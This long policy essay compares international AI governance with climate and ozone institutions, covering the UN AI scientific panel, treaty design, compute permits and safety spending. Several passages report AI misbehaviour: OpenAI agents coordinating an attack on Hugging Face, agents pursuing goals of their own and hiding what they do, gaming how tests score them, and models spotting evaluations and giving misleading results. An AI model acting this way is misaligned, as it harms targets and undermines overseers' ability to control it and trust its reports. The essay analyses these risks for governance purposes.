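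The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce one report a year and can add briefs on particular subjects. It summarises existing research without prescribing policy, and its remit excludes military AI.

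More than 2,600 people applied for these unpaid posts, according to the panel's FAQ. António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, the Inquirer reports. The panel still includes two American and two Chinese scientists.

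The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio therefore leads both bodies. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) and its first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, in September. Its next annual report is meant to inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

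| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | General-purpose AI: abilities, risks and safeguards | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Writers | Hundreds of unpaid scientists | More than 100 experts | 40 unpaid members |
| Governments' role | Approve the outline and the summary, nominate authors | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members |
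| Money | Mostly voluntary payments by governments | British government | UN staff support; gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Schedule | A cycle of six to eight years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs |

The UN panel is less secure than it looks in the table. It depends on donations, and the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference at the session that opens in September 2027, well before the members' term ends.

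Neither AI body needs governments to approve its text, and the UN panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to its FAQ. This protects the scientists, but it also leaves governments free to ignore a document they never agreed to. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy is fragile. He thinks climate science shows what a body can achieve if it gets the balance right, and that institutions which lose it "wither".

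In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) doubts that the UN panel can be as non-political as it claims. Its members warn that a few companies and countries hold most of the power over AI, but they also want AI to spread quickly to poorer countries, which would make those countries more dependent on the same companies. McNeil argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already a political choice. IPCC authors make such choices too, but government delegates review the summary and can object to them, while the UN panel's experts make them alone.

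Adding an approval session might not help now, because it would let Washington and Beijing veto any sentence. American officials pushed in 1988 for governments to run the IPCC, partly because they were wary of what independent scientists might recommend. In 2026 American officials opposed an AI panel that governments don't run, and it is unclear what design they would have accepted.

### Can a yearly report keep up with AI?

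The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow between 3.3-fold and eightfold in a year, and at least 4,000-fold over a seven-year IPCC cycle. The trend may not last that long, but an AI report on the IPCC's timetable would be out of date by the time it was published, and even a yearly report would be out of date for part of the year.

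The usual remedy is to publish interim updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year couldn't capture the pace of change. They published a first "Key Update" in October 2025, nine months after the first report, and a second in November on how companies manage risks. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update found that the number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled that year but that nobody knew how well the frameworks worked. Similarly, a group of climate scientists led by Piers Forster has updated the IPCC's main figures every year since 2023 without waiting for the next cycle.

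The UN panel has been faster still. It wrote its July report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published its brief on Hugging Face ten weeks after the attack. That is impressively fast for the UN, but it leaves less time for checking. The members described the July report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, most of which was still to come, and they released the brief as an "advance unedited version". Mistakes can do serious damage to a body that relies entirely on its reputation. Despite its rounds of review, the IPCC wrongly stated in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and opponents of climate policy used the error against it for years.

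The pace of AI is a good reason for a panel to report more often than the IPCC does, but it doesn't rule out having one. Ministers may not have time to read the updates, though, and a government that takes two years to pass a law won't necessarily act sooner because a panel reports every three months.

### Who holds the evidence?

Anyone can download temperature records, satellite measurements and the results of the main climate models. Private companies have sometimes left climate findings unpublished. Exxon's scientists, for example, predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s. But university researchers could study the same atmosphere and reach the same answer.

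An AI panel can't independently assess models that only their developers can see. Outsiders can test a released model, but they usually can't examine its training data, the results of failed safety tests or how the company uses the model internally. The UN panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. This is sensible, but it means independent scientists may know least about the most dangerous systems. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess such models, and that institutions able to assess them independently are still "embryonic".

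Companies can help by giving outside researchers access to internal evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in reviewing the International AI Safety Report, but reviewers choose what to reveal, so a company may share only the evidence that reassures. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a better example of useful access. METR could describe what OpenAI's agents had written to one another, which nobody could have learned from public information. It published its findings in August, so the UN panel had independent evidence to draw on when writing its brief. But OpenAI was under heavy pressure to explain the attack because the victim had already made it public. A company has much less reason to open its records after a near miss that nobody outside the company has noticed.

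Under the EU's AI Act, a separate panel of independent scientists can ask the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. These powers are too new to have much of a record, and confidentiality rules limit what the scientists could publish. The UN panel has no such powers and can only summarise what others disclose, so it would benefit greatly if governments required developers to report incidents and test results.

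### What if experts disagree about how the harm would happen?

The IPCC could build consensus because climate scientists already agreed on the basic mechanism of climate change, but AI experts have no similar agreement about AI risk. If an AI panel includes only what everyone accepts, it may leave out the most serious risks just because people disagree about them.

The IPCC made this kind of mistake with sea level. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s but left out the possibility that ice sheets would slide into the sea faster, because scientists couldn't agree on a number. The summary mentioned the omission, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 cm for the worst case. The IPCC handled the problem better in 2021, when it gave a likely range that reached about one metre by 2100 with very high emissions and said separately that it could not rule out a rise approaching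 two metres.

The UN panel's members say they want to document both agreement and disagreement. But Ressa told reporters that they had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). These aims are hard to combine. For example, if half of the 40 members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the other half at 0.1%, they could all agree that the risk is not zero, but a minister would learn much more from the two estimates and the reasons for them.

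The panel's work so far is less bland than this example suggests. In July its members agreed that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. They also listed questions they could not answer with confidence, such as how much easier AI makes it for non-state groups to create a pandemic.

The September brief shows how a panel can report two interpretations of the same event. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel's default explanation for the Hugging Face attack was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

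Bengio was more definite in the release. He said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it), and that all three had now come together in a real system. Sceptics could accept the last two conditions but argue that agents trying to work out how a test scored them were cutting corners rather than pursuing a goal of their own. Researchers could investigate that question, which makes it more useful than another argument about the probability of extinction.

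### AI has no global temperature

AI has no agreed equivalent of the rise in global temperature since the nineteenth century, which governments can use to summarise climate policy in one number. That number is imperfect, but it lets them set a goal and see whether they are missing it.

A panel could count harmful incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses OECD data to show documented incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. However, the OECD finds incidents largely through news reports, so the count also rises when journalists write more about AI. A government could also learn little from the count about a disaster that had never happened before.

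Researchers can measure capability more directly, by testing what a model can do. But capability is a possible cause of harm rather than the harm itself, so it is more like the amount of carbon dioxide in the air than like temperature. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how much more dangerous the world becomes when AI can complete tasks that are twice as long.

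Tests of AI models are also less reliable than thermometers. The UN panel warns that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can produce misleading results. It adds that testers often examine a model alone, although the risk also depends on the tools it can use, the people using it and the other agents it interacts with.

A panel could still do useful work without a single headline number by using several rough indicators, such as the length of tasks that agents can complete, the number of serious incidents and the share of tests in which models break safety rules. The 1992 climate convention also contained no temperature limit, and governments did not formally adopt the 2°C goal until 2010. An AI panel could help most by persuading developers to define and report the same few indicators, so that figures can be compared from year to year.

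### Did the IPCC change policy?

IPCC reports have often come shortly before treaties. The first came out in 1990, two years before the climate convention. The second came two years before the Kyoto Protocol, and the fifth was completed a year before the Paris Agreement. But the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, as the third report was coming out, and two years after the fourth, the Copenhagen summit failed to produce a binding treaty. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. They might have risen faster without the IPCC, but nobody can tell by how much.

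The IPCC's clearest influence on policy came from its special report on 1.5°C of warming, which governments requested at the Paris climate conference and the IPCC published in October 2018. The report found that keeping to that limit would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. Britain's official climate advisers relied on this finding when they recommended a net-zero target, Britain made the target law in June 2019, and many other countries chose the same date. The report gave a specific target and deadline to governments that already wanted to act, but it had much less effect on the others. Two months after delegates had approved the summary line by line, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN conference "welcome" the report. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

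This record supports modest expectations for an AI panel, though a trusted one could change more behaviour on AI than the IPCC has on climate. Better science doesn't stop a state from free-riding on climate, but a government that became convinced an AI race was very dangerous would have a selfish reason to slow down. The panel would have to convince leaders in Washington or Beijing, however, and the American government voted against the UN panel's members before they had produced any work.

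In the 1990s, governments agreed to act on climate change before the science was certain. They signed the climate convention when the IPCC still couldn't clearly detect human influence in the temperature record, and they agreed on the Kyoto Protocol when the IPCC had reported only a "discernible" influence. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI, in which proof may arrive too late to be of use. The climate precedent suggests that a panel can help governments start acting before proof arrives.

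In the near term, the UN panel is most likely to influence the language governments use in negotiations. Its September brief defines a loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. American and Chinese officials could borrow that definition for their incident channel, at least for civilian systems. A conditional treaty like Barten's would also need someone to decide how unreliable control must become before training stops. The panel could supply evidence for that decision, but its mandate doesn't let it tell governments what to decide.

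## What do climate and ozone agreements teach about international rules for AI?

Governments act on scientific advice only if they have a reason to, and some treaties give them much better reasons than others. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, partly because members refuse to trade in those chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for rich countries only, and the Paris Agreement lets every country choose its own. Montreal has worked far better than the other two. International rules for AI currently look most like Paris, although AI shares one helpful feature with the ozone problem: a few companies make most of the important products.

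### How the Montreal Protocol made states act

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had firmly shown that CFCs were causing the hole.

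The Montreal Protocol limits each member's consumption of the listed chemicals, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A few factories and the customs service can supply all three numbers. Each chemical is weighted by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6. The limit applies to the weighted total, so a country could decide which CFCs to give up first.

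Governments had to deal with only a few CFC producers. The largest, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. Refrigerators that ran on the new gases kept food just as cold, so most consumers hardly noticed the change.

From 1990, members stopped importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and a few years later they stopped exporting to them as well, so each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and the Multilateral Fund covered their extra costs. The fund is still operating and reports that it has helped 128 developing countries plan how to collect and destroy old stocks.

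Members can also bring forward the deadline for phasing out a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty, if two-thirds of them agree, including majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. The new date binds even those who voted against it. In 1987 members agreed only to halve CFC use by the end of the century, but by 1992 they had decided that rich countries should stop almost completely by 1996.

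Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and Carbon News reports that countries have phased out over 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it controls. Under current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over Antarctica, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, though a single year proves little because the hole's size also depends on the weather.

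Scientists can detect cheating on CFCs by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, when almost nobody should have been making the chemical. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and members agreed in 2016 to cut these too. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes members as still working on both phase-outs and refilling the fund for 2027 to 2029. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) estimates that ambitious cuts, combined with more efficient cooling, could avoid 460 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over four decades. This is an advocacy group's optimistic estimate, and it equals about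 eight years of current global emissions.

### What Kyoto and Paris achieved

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to bring their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. China and India had no targets. Months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) blames over-optimistic negotiators for ignoring such warnings.

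Perlo also writes that many countries missed their Kyoto targets, which is only partly true. The 36 countries that took part throughout all formally met theirs, though nine needed to buy credits, and the collapse of Soviet industry after 1990 accounted for much of the emissions cut in others. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and withdrew. Countries could therefore avoid Kyoto's penalty by leaving, whereas Montreal's trade rules penalised countries outside the agreement.

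The Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing a target or leaving. The table gives the UN Environment Programme's estimates from October 2026, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

| What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| Carry out all their pledges, followed by similar efforts | 2.6°C |
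| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |
| Cut emissions as fast as the UN thinks possible | About 1.5°C, after a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C |

To follow the last path, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of 11 to 15%. Emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year too high for that path, or 6 billion too high for one that stays below 2°C, according to the UN text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Both tonnage figures assume that countries also carry out the pledges they made conditional on outside help.

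Emissions have still grown more slowly in the Paris years than in the Kyoto years. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. Some of the slowdown is due to Paris, because the UN finds that climate policies have had a real effect, but cheap solar panels and wind turbines and the pandemic also slowed the growth.

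The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. It will also leave the 1992 climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*. Lawyers dispute whether a president alone can withdraw the country from the convention (Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* sets out the arguments), but the withdrawal may prove lasting, according to Resources, an American policy magazine.

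The American withdrawal helped raise the UN's projection of global warming. In 2025 the UN expected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries kept their pledges, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). A year later the figure was 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UN report, attributed the change to the withdrawal and to corrections of past emissions data, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. American emissions also rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's. The gap between pledges and actual policies appeared to narrow, but only because the UN had stopped counting the American pledge.

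### Is AI more like ozone or carbon?

AI has few producers, as ozone-depleting chemicals did. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable models, whereas carbon dioxide comes from billions of cars, boilers and farms. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government could regulate every frontier developer with a few dozen inspectors, at least until cheaper methods let many more companies build frontier models.

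Substitutes are much harder to find for AI than they were for CFCs, which other gases could replace. A few AI systems are similarly replaceable. For example, a laboratory that wants to predict the shapes of proteins can use a specialised model with no general abilities. But companies and armies want general models because they can do almost anything. The only real substitute would be an equally capable model that people could reliably control, and nobody knows how to build one and prove that it is safe. If a company found a cheap way to do so, it might lobby for strict rules, as DuPont did once it had something else to sell. This is a good political reason to fund safety research, in addition to the technical ones.

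Montreal negotiators could also count what they wanted to limit, and they knew how much harm each tonne did. Compute can be counted too, but the abilities a developer can get from a given amount of it grow every year, while the harm done by a tonne of CFC-11 stays the same. There is also no equivalent of the air samples that exposed the factories in eastern China, because a secret training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere.

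The comparison therefore works better for chips than for models, because governments can count chips and restrict trade in them. Even for chips it is limited, because members of the Montreal Protocol wanted to eliminate CFCs, while governments that worry about AI chips also want to buy more of them.

### AI's version of pledge and review

Most of what governments and companies have agreed about AI works like the Paris Agreement, with voluntary promises and regular meetings. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

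Later summits were broader but weaker on safety. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a declaration that Perlo calls "watery". A year later in Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed another non-binding text. Perlo wanted the summits to start negotiating binding rules straight away, because governments took 21 years of climate conferences to reach the Paris Agreement and are unlikely to have that long to deal with AI.

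The UN has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created alongside its scientific panel. Governments, companies and campaigners first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI and can't bind anyone. Its advantage is that every country can take part, including the many that the summits at first left out.

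President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

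| | What members promise or report | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | National targets, and a progress report every two years | UN expert teams | No penalty |
| AI summits | Shared aims, with no regular national reports | Nobody | Nothing |
| Companies' Seoul commitments | Published safety frameworks | Outside researchers, if they choose to | Bad publicity |
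| White House accord | Internal controls and a board committee | An outside auditor and an overseer Trump promised to name | No legal penalty |
| Global Dialogue | Governments exchange views | Nobody | Nothing |

The accord's auditors improve on Seoul because they could see evidence that outsiders can't. But an auditor needs a standard to measure a company against, and so far each company defines unacceptable risk for itself.

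The main weakness of AI's arrangements compared with the Paris Agreement is that companies' safety pledges have no common unit. Countries state their climate pledges in tonnes or percentages, so the UN can add them up every year and publish how far they fall short of what is needed. Nobody can add one company's promise to test for cyberattack skills to another's promise to guard its models against theft. Until developers report in a common unit, an annual estimate like the UN's will not be possible for AI safety pledges.

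Companies can also rewrite their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It faced no penalty, just as a government faces none for leaving the Paris Agreement. But OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models after the September incident, even though doing so hurt the company, so voluntary restraint has some value.

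Pledges sometimes also become law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Supporters of the Paris Agreement likewise hoped that countries would find it easier to require something at home after promising it voluntarily.

### Could a club make outsiders pay?

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed adding trade penalties like the Montreal Protocol's to climate agreements. A group of countries would agree on a minimum carbon price, trade freely with one another, and charge a tariff on imports from countries outside the group. The tariff would apply to all imports, however little pollution their production causes, to make staying out expensive. In his model, a tariff of a few per cent drew most of the world into a club with a carbon price of $25 a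 tonne, but far fewer countries joined at much higher carbon prices.

The earlier example of ten states shows how a club could overcome free-riding. Each state paid 3 for a cut that returned only 1 to it, so it lost 2 by acting. If every club member imposes a tariff that costs each outsider 0.4, a state that stays out of a three-member club loses 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would lose by joining. If the club has six members, staying out costs 2.4, so every remaining state does better by joining. A club therefore needs enough members at the start, and a small one may collapse.

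The closest thing in practice to a climate club is the EU's carbon border levy, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. Developing countries call it a unilateral trade measure that harms them, and they wanted the 2026 climate conference to address it, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The article comes from an advocacy network that sides with those countries, but any club can be expected to draw this complaint. The Montreal Protocol's fund reduced such objections by paying poorer countries to join.

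For AI, chips are the obvious thing to withhold. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that accept the same rules, and use export controls against those that might undercut these efforts. Losing access to advanced chips would hurt an AI developer far more than a tariff of a few per cent hurts a steel exporter, so the club could begin with the few countries that control the supply.

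American export controls don't currently work this way, because China can't get the best chips by adopting better safety rules. With nothing to gain from complying, the Chinese government will keep investing in making its own chips. To turn the controls into a club, Washington would have to promise chips to any country that met the standard, including China.

Another weakness of the plan, less serious in Nordhaus's club, is that the country that can most easily punish others, the United States, is also home to most of the companies that need restraining. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold chipmaking machines and chips from the United States, but both depend on it for their security. A chip club could therefore spread American rules widely without making them strict.

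### Permits for compute

Carbon trading offers another idea. In 2005 the EU capped emissions from power stations and factories and let companies buy and sell permits within the cap. It issued too many permits at first and the price collapsed, but after regulators tightened the cap, emissions fell to roughly 47% below their 2005 level. Cheap renewable energy and the 2008 recession account for part of that fall.

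Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposes a similar market for compute:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using the amount of compute and other signs of capability.
2. It caps the total compute that developers may use for such runs in a given period.
3. Independent evaluators give each developer a risk multiplier.
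4. Developers buy permits at auction and can trade them.
5. Random audits and rising penalties deter cheating, and the auction money pays for auditors and safety work in countries that lack them.

Suppose two developers each want to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. The first has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, so it needs permits for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the second has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2, so it needs permits for 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times as many. The second developer could spend less on permits by improving its safeguards. This financial incentive is an attraction of the scheme, since companies now bear most of the cost of caution themselves while their rivals share the benefit.

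Christoph calls compute an "even better measuring stick" than carbon but concedes that "compute is not harm". The concession matters more than he suggests. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so the climate is no worse off if one company buys everyone else's permits. But if ten AI developers each hold permits for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and the richest buys them all, it can train one model with 10²⁷ FLOP, perhaps the most powerful ever built. Total compute stays within the cap, but the danger may well have grown. The market would also need a limit on the size of any single run.

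A compute cap would also go out of date much faster than a carbon cap. The EU lowers its carbon cap by about 4% of the original level each year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a regulator who wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to cut the compute cap by two-thirds every year, and few governments could withstand the lobbying against that. Finally, Christoph's multiplier requires the subjective judgement of a model's abilities that he chose compute to avoid. Evaluators would have to decide whether a developer's multiplier should be 0.5 or 2. Millions of dollars would depend on their decision, and they would be testing models that can detect when they are being tested.

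Permits could still work within one country or the EU, where a single authority can issue them and collect fines. Between rival powers, they would need the same inspectors as any other limit on compute. The two governments would also have to agree on how to divide the initial permits, which would again raise the dispute over freezing one side's lead.

### Advice from people who worked on climate

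Some climate practitioners have begun advising the AI field. *Notes from the other existential risk* draws five lessons from a career spent on climate change, each based on a mistake campaigners made. They treated 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds, and then had to explain that passing it didn't mean all was lost. For years they dismissed adaptation as surrender. They also misjudged China, relied too much on facts and fear, and expected too much from crises.

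The lesson about adaptation applies well to AI. Limiting who can build a dangerous system works only while there are few builders, so governments also need defences that work no matter who builds it. The lesson about the cliff is more doubtful. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups cooperated only when they knew exactly where the threshold was, so a simple target may have done more good than harm, even though scientists found it too neat. AI researchers do argue a lot about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and a date is much less useful to a regulator than a limit.

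After the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, many climate campaigners saw China as a wrecker of climate talks. China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. *Notes* suggests that people who describe China as a permanent opponent on AI may be making the same mistake, and that talk of an AI race conveniently helps American companies avoid rules at home.

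This is a fair warning against writing a country off, but it is weak evidence about treaties. China built its solar industry for profit and energy security, and it still accepts no international limit that carries a penalty. It helped the climate because the solar panels it wanted to sell happened to reduce emissions. The equivalent in AI would be a Chinese company that made money by selling safer models. *Notes* also counts China's support for open models as constructive, but anyone worried about terrorists misusing AI would count it against China.

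Other lessons are about domestic politics. An energy researcher writing in Resources points out that American communities accept wind farms and oil wells more readily when they share in the income. Data centres also face local opposition, which has already stopped or delayed about $156 billion of investment.

Readers have objected that such lessons mostly show how hard it is to act wisely and don't tell anyone in AI what to do. Josephine Schwab, who leads an AI governance research team, accepted that one of her articles was more diagnosis than advice, then suggested three actions. She said governments should ban the deployment of models that cross specific capability thresholds, treaties should put countries that leave at a disadvantage, and campaigners should use the political contacts that climate groups have spent decades building.

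The last of the three is easy to start but would have a modest effect. Capability thresholds are harder, as Schwab admits, because the tests keep going out of date. Penalising exit is the most valuable, and the ozone and Kyoto records both support it, but a government can avoid the penalty by never signing. The Montreal Protocol solved that problem by penalising countries that stayed out, though only countries with something to withhold can do this.

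### One treaty or many institutions?

Rules for AI will probably come from a regime complex, the political science term for several overlapping institutions that govern one problem with none in overall charge. Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy this way in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), and argued that loosely linked institutions can adapt faster than one comprehensive treaty. AI already has the UN panel and Dialogue, the summits, the US–China channel, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, though nobody planned how they would fit together.

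The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, COP31, shows what can go wrong when every country has to agree. It ran almost 50 hours late and ended without an overall agreement, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Russia and 22 Arab countries opposed explicitly mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out, and the EU, Britain and several island states rejected a text that left it out, as Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*. The United States didn't attend, for the second year in a row.

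About 80 countries went ahead without the rest and signed up to a target of getting 35% of the energy they use from electricity by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Ana Toni, who ran the previous conference, said that countries had already agreed on much of what they must do and that "implementing it does not require consensus". Groups of willing countries could likewise share AI incident reports, pay for safety research and agree on common tests. Each of these would help even if some large countries stayed away.

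A patchwork of institutions is a bad way to stop an uncontrolled AI system from escaping, because one careless developer is enough to cause an escape. If rules differ between countries, a company can also move its riskiest training to the country with the loosest rules. Preventing an escape therefore calls for a binding agreement, but it could cover only this danger and include only the few states that host frontier developers or supply their chips. Other issues could be left to the other institutions.

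The ozone treaty is an encouraging example of a narrow agreement. The Montreal Protocol dealt with chemicals used in refrigeration and aerosols, while Kyoto dealt with the whole economy. Yet Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol would have cut greenhouse emissions by five or six times as much as Kyoto's targets required, because CFCs also trap heat. A treaty covering only the largest training runs would similarly leave out most of what worries people about AI, but the United States and China would have far less to argue about.

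## How much money and effort would a comparable priority justify?

Treating AI as seriously as climate change or nuclear weapons would justify spending much more than governments now do on making it safe, probably several billion dollars a year. Even a narrow treaty on the largest training runs would need inspectors, laboratories and a budget. A more precise figure is hard to give because there is no single climate or nuclear budget to match, and nobody has measured how much safer an extra billion dollars would make AI.

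### What the world spends now

Climate finance is by far the largest sum. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about $2 trillion in 2024 and an estimated $2.06 trillion in 2025. Most of it is investment that earns a return. Nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions went into energy, transport and buildings, where, for example, a wind farm sells electricity and a better-insulated office costs less to heat. Households spent about $330 billion, much of it on electric cars and heat pumps they wanted anyway. Grants were only $134 billion, about 7% of the total.

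The nine nuclear powers spent $118.8 billion on their weapons in 2025, according to a campaign group's estimate in Defense Daily's *U.S., Other Powers Increased Spending On Nuclear Weapons In 2025* (2026). The campaigners would say this money funds the danger itself, though supporters of deterrence would say it helps prevent war. Efforts to control the danger receive far less money. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, with 39% of the operating part going to nuclear verification. Philanthropists give about $45 million a year to reduce nuclear risk, less than half of it for work on catastrophic risks, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season* puts philanthropic funding at about $30 million.

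The figures for AI safety are much rougher. The UK AI Security Institute, the best-funded public body of its kind, reported a budget of £66 million a year in 2025, while its American counterpart began with about $10 million. Philanthropists appear to have given more than $100 million in 2024, based on published grants. There is no reliable total for companies. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had at the time to a team researching how to control superintelligence, but *Fortune* reported a year later that the team had never received it. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

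| Spending | Amount a year | Year | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate finance | $2 trillion | 2024 | Abraham and colleagues | Public and private investment, loans and grants |
| Nuclear weapons | $118.8 billion | 2025 | Defense Daily | Nine countries' arsenals |
| IAEA regular budget | €442 million | 2026 | IAEA | Inspections, nuclear safety, promotion of nuclear technology |
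| IAEA verification | €171 million | 2026 | IAEA | Safeguards only |
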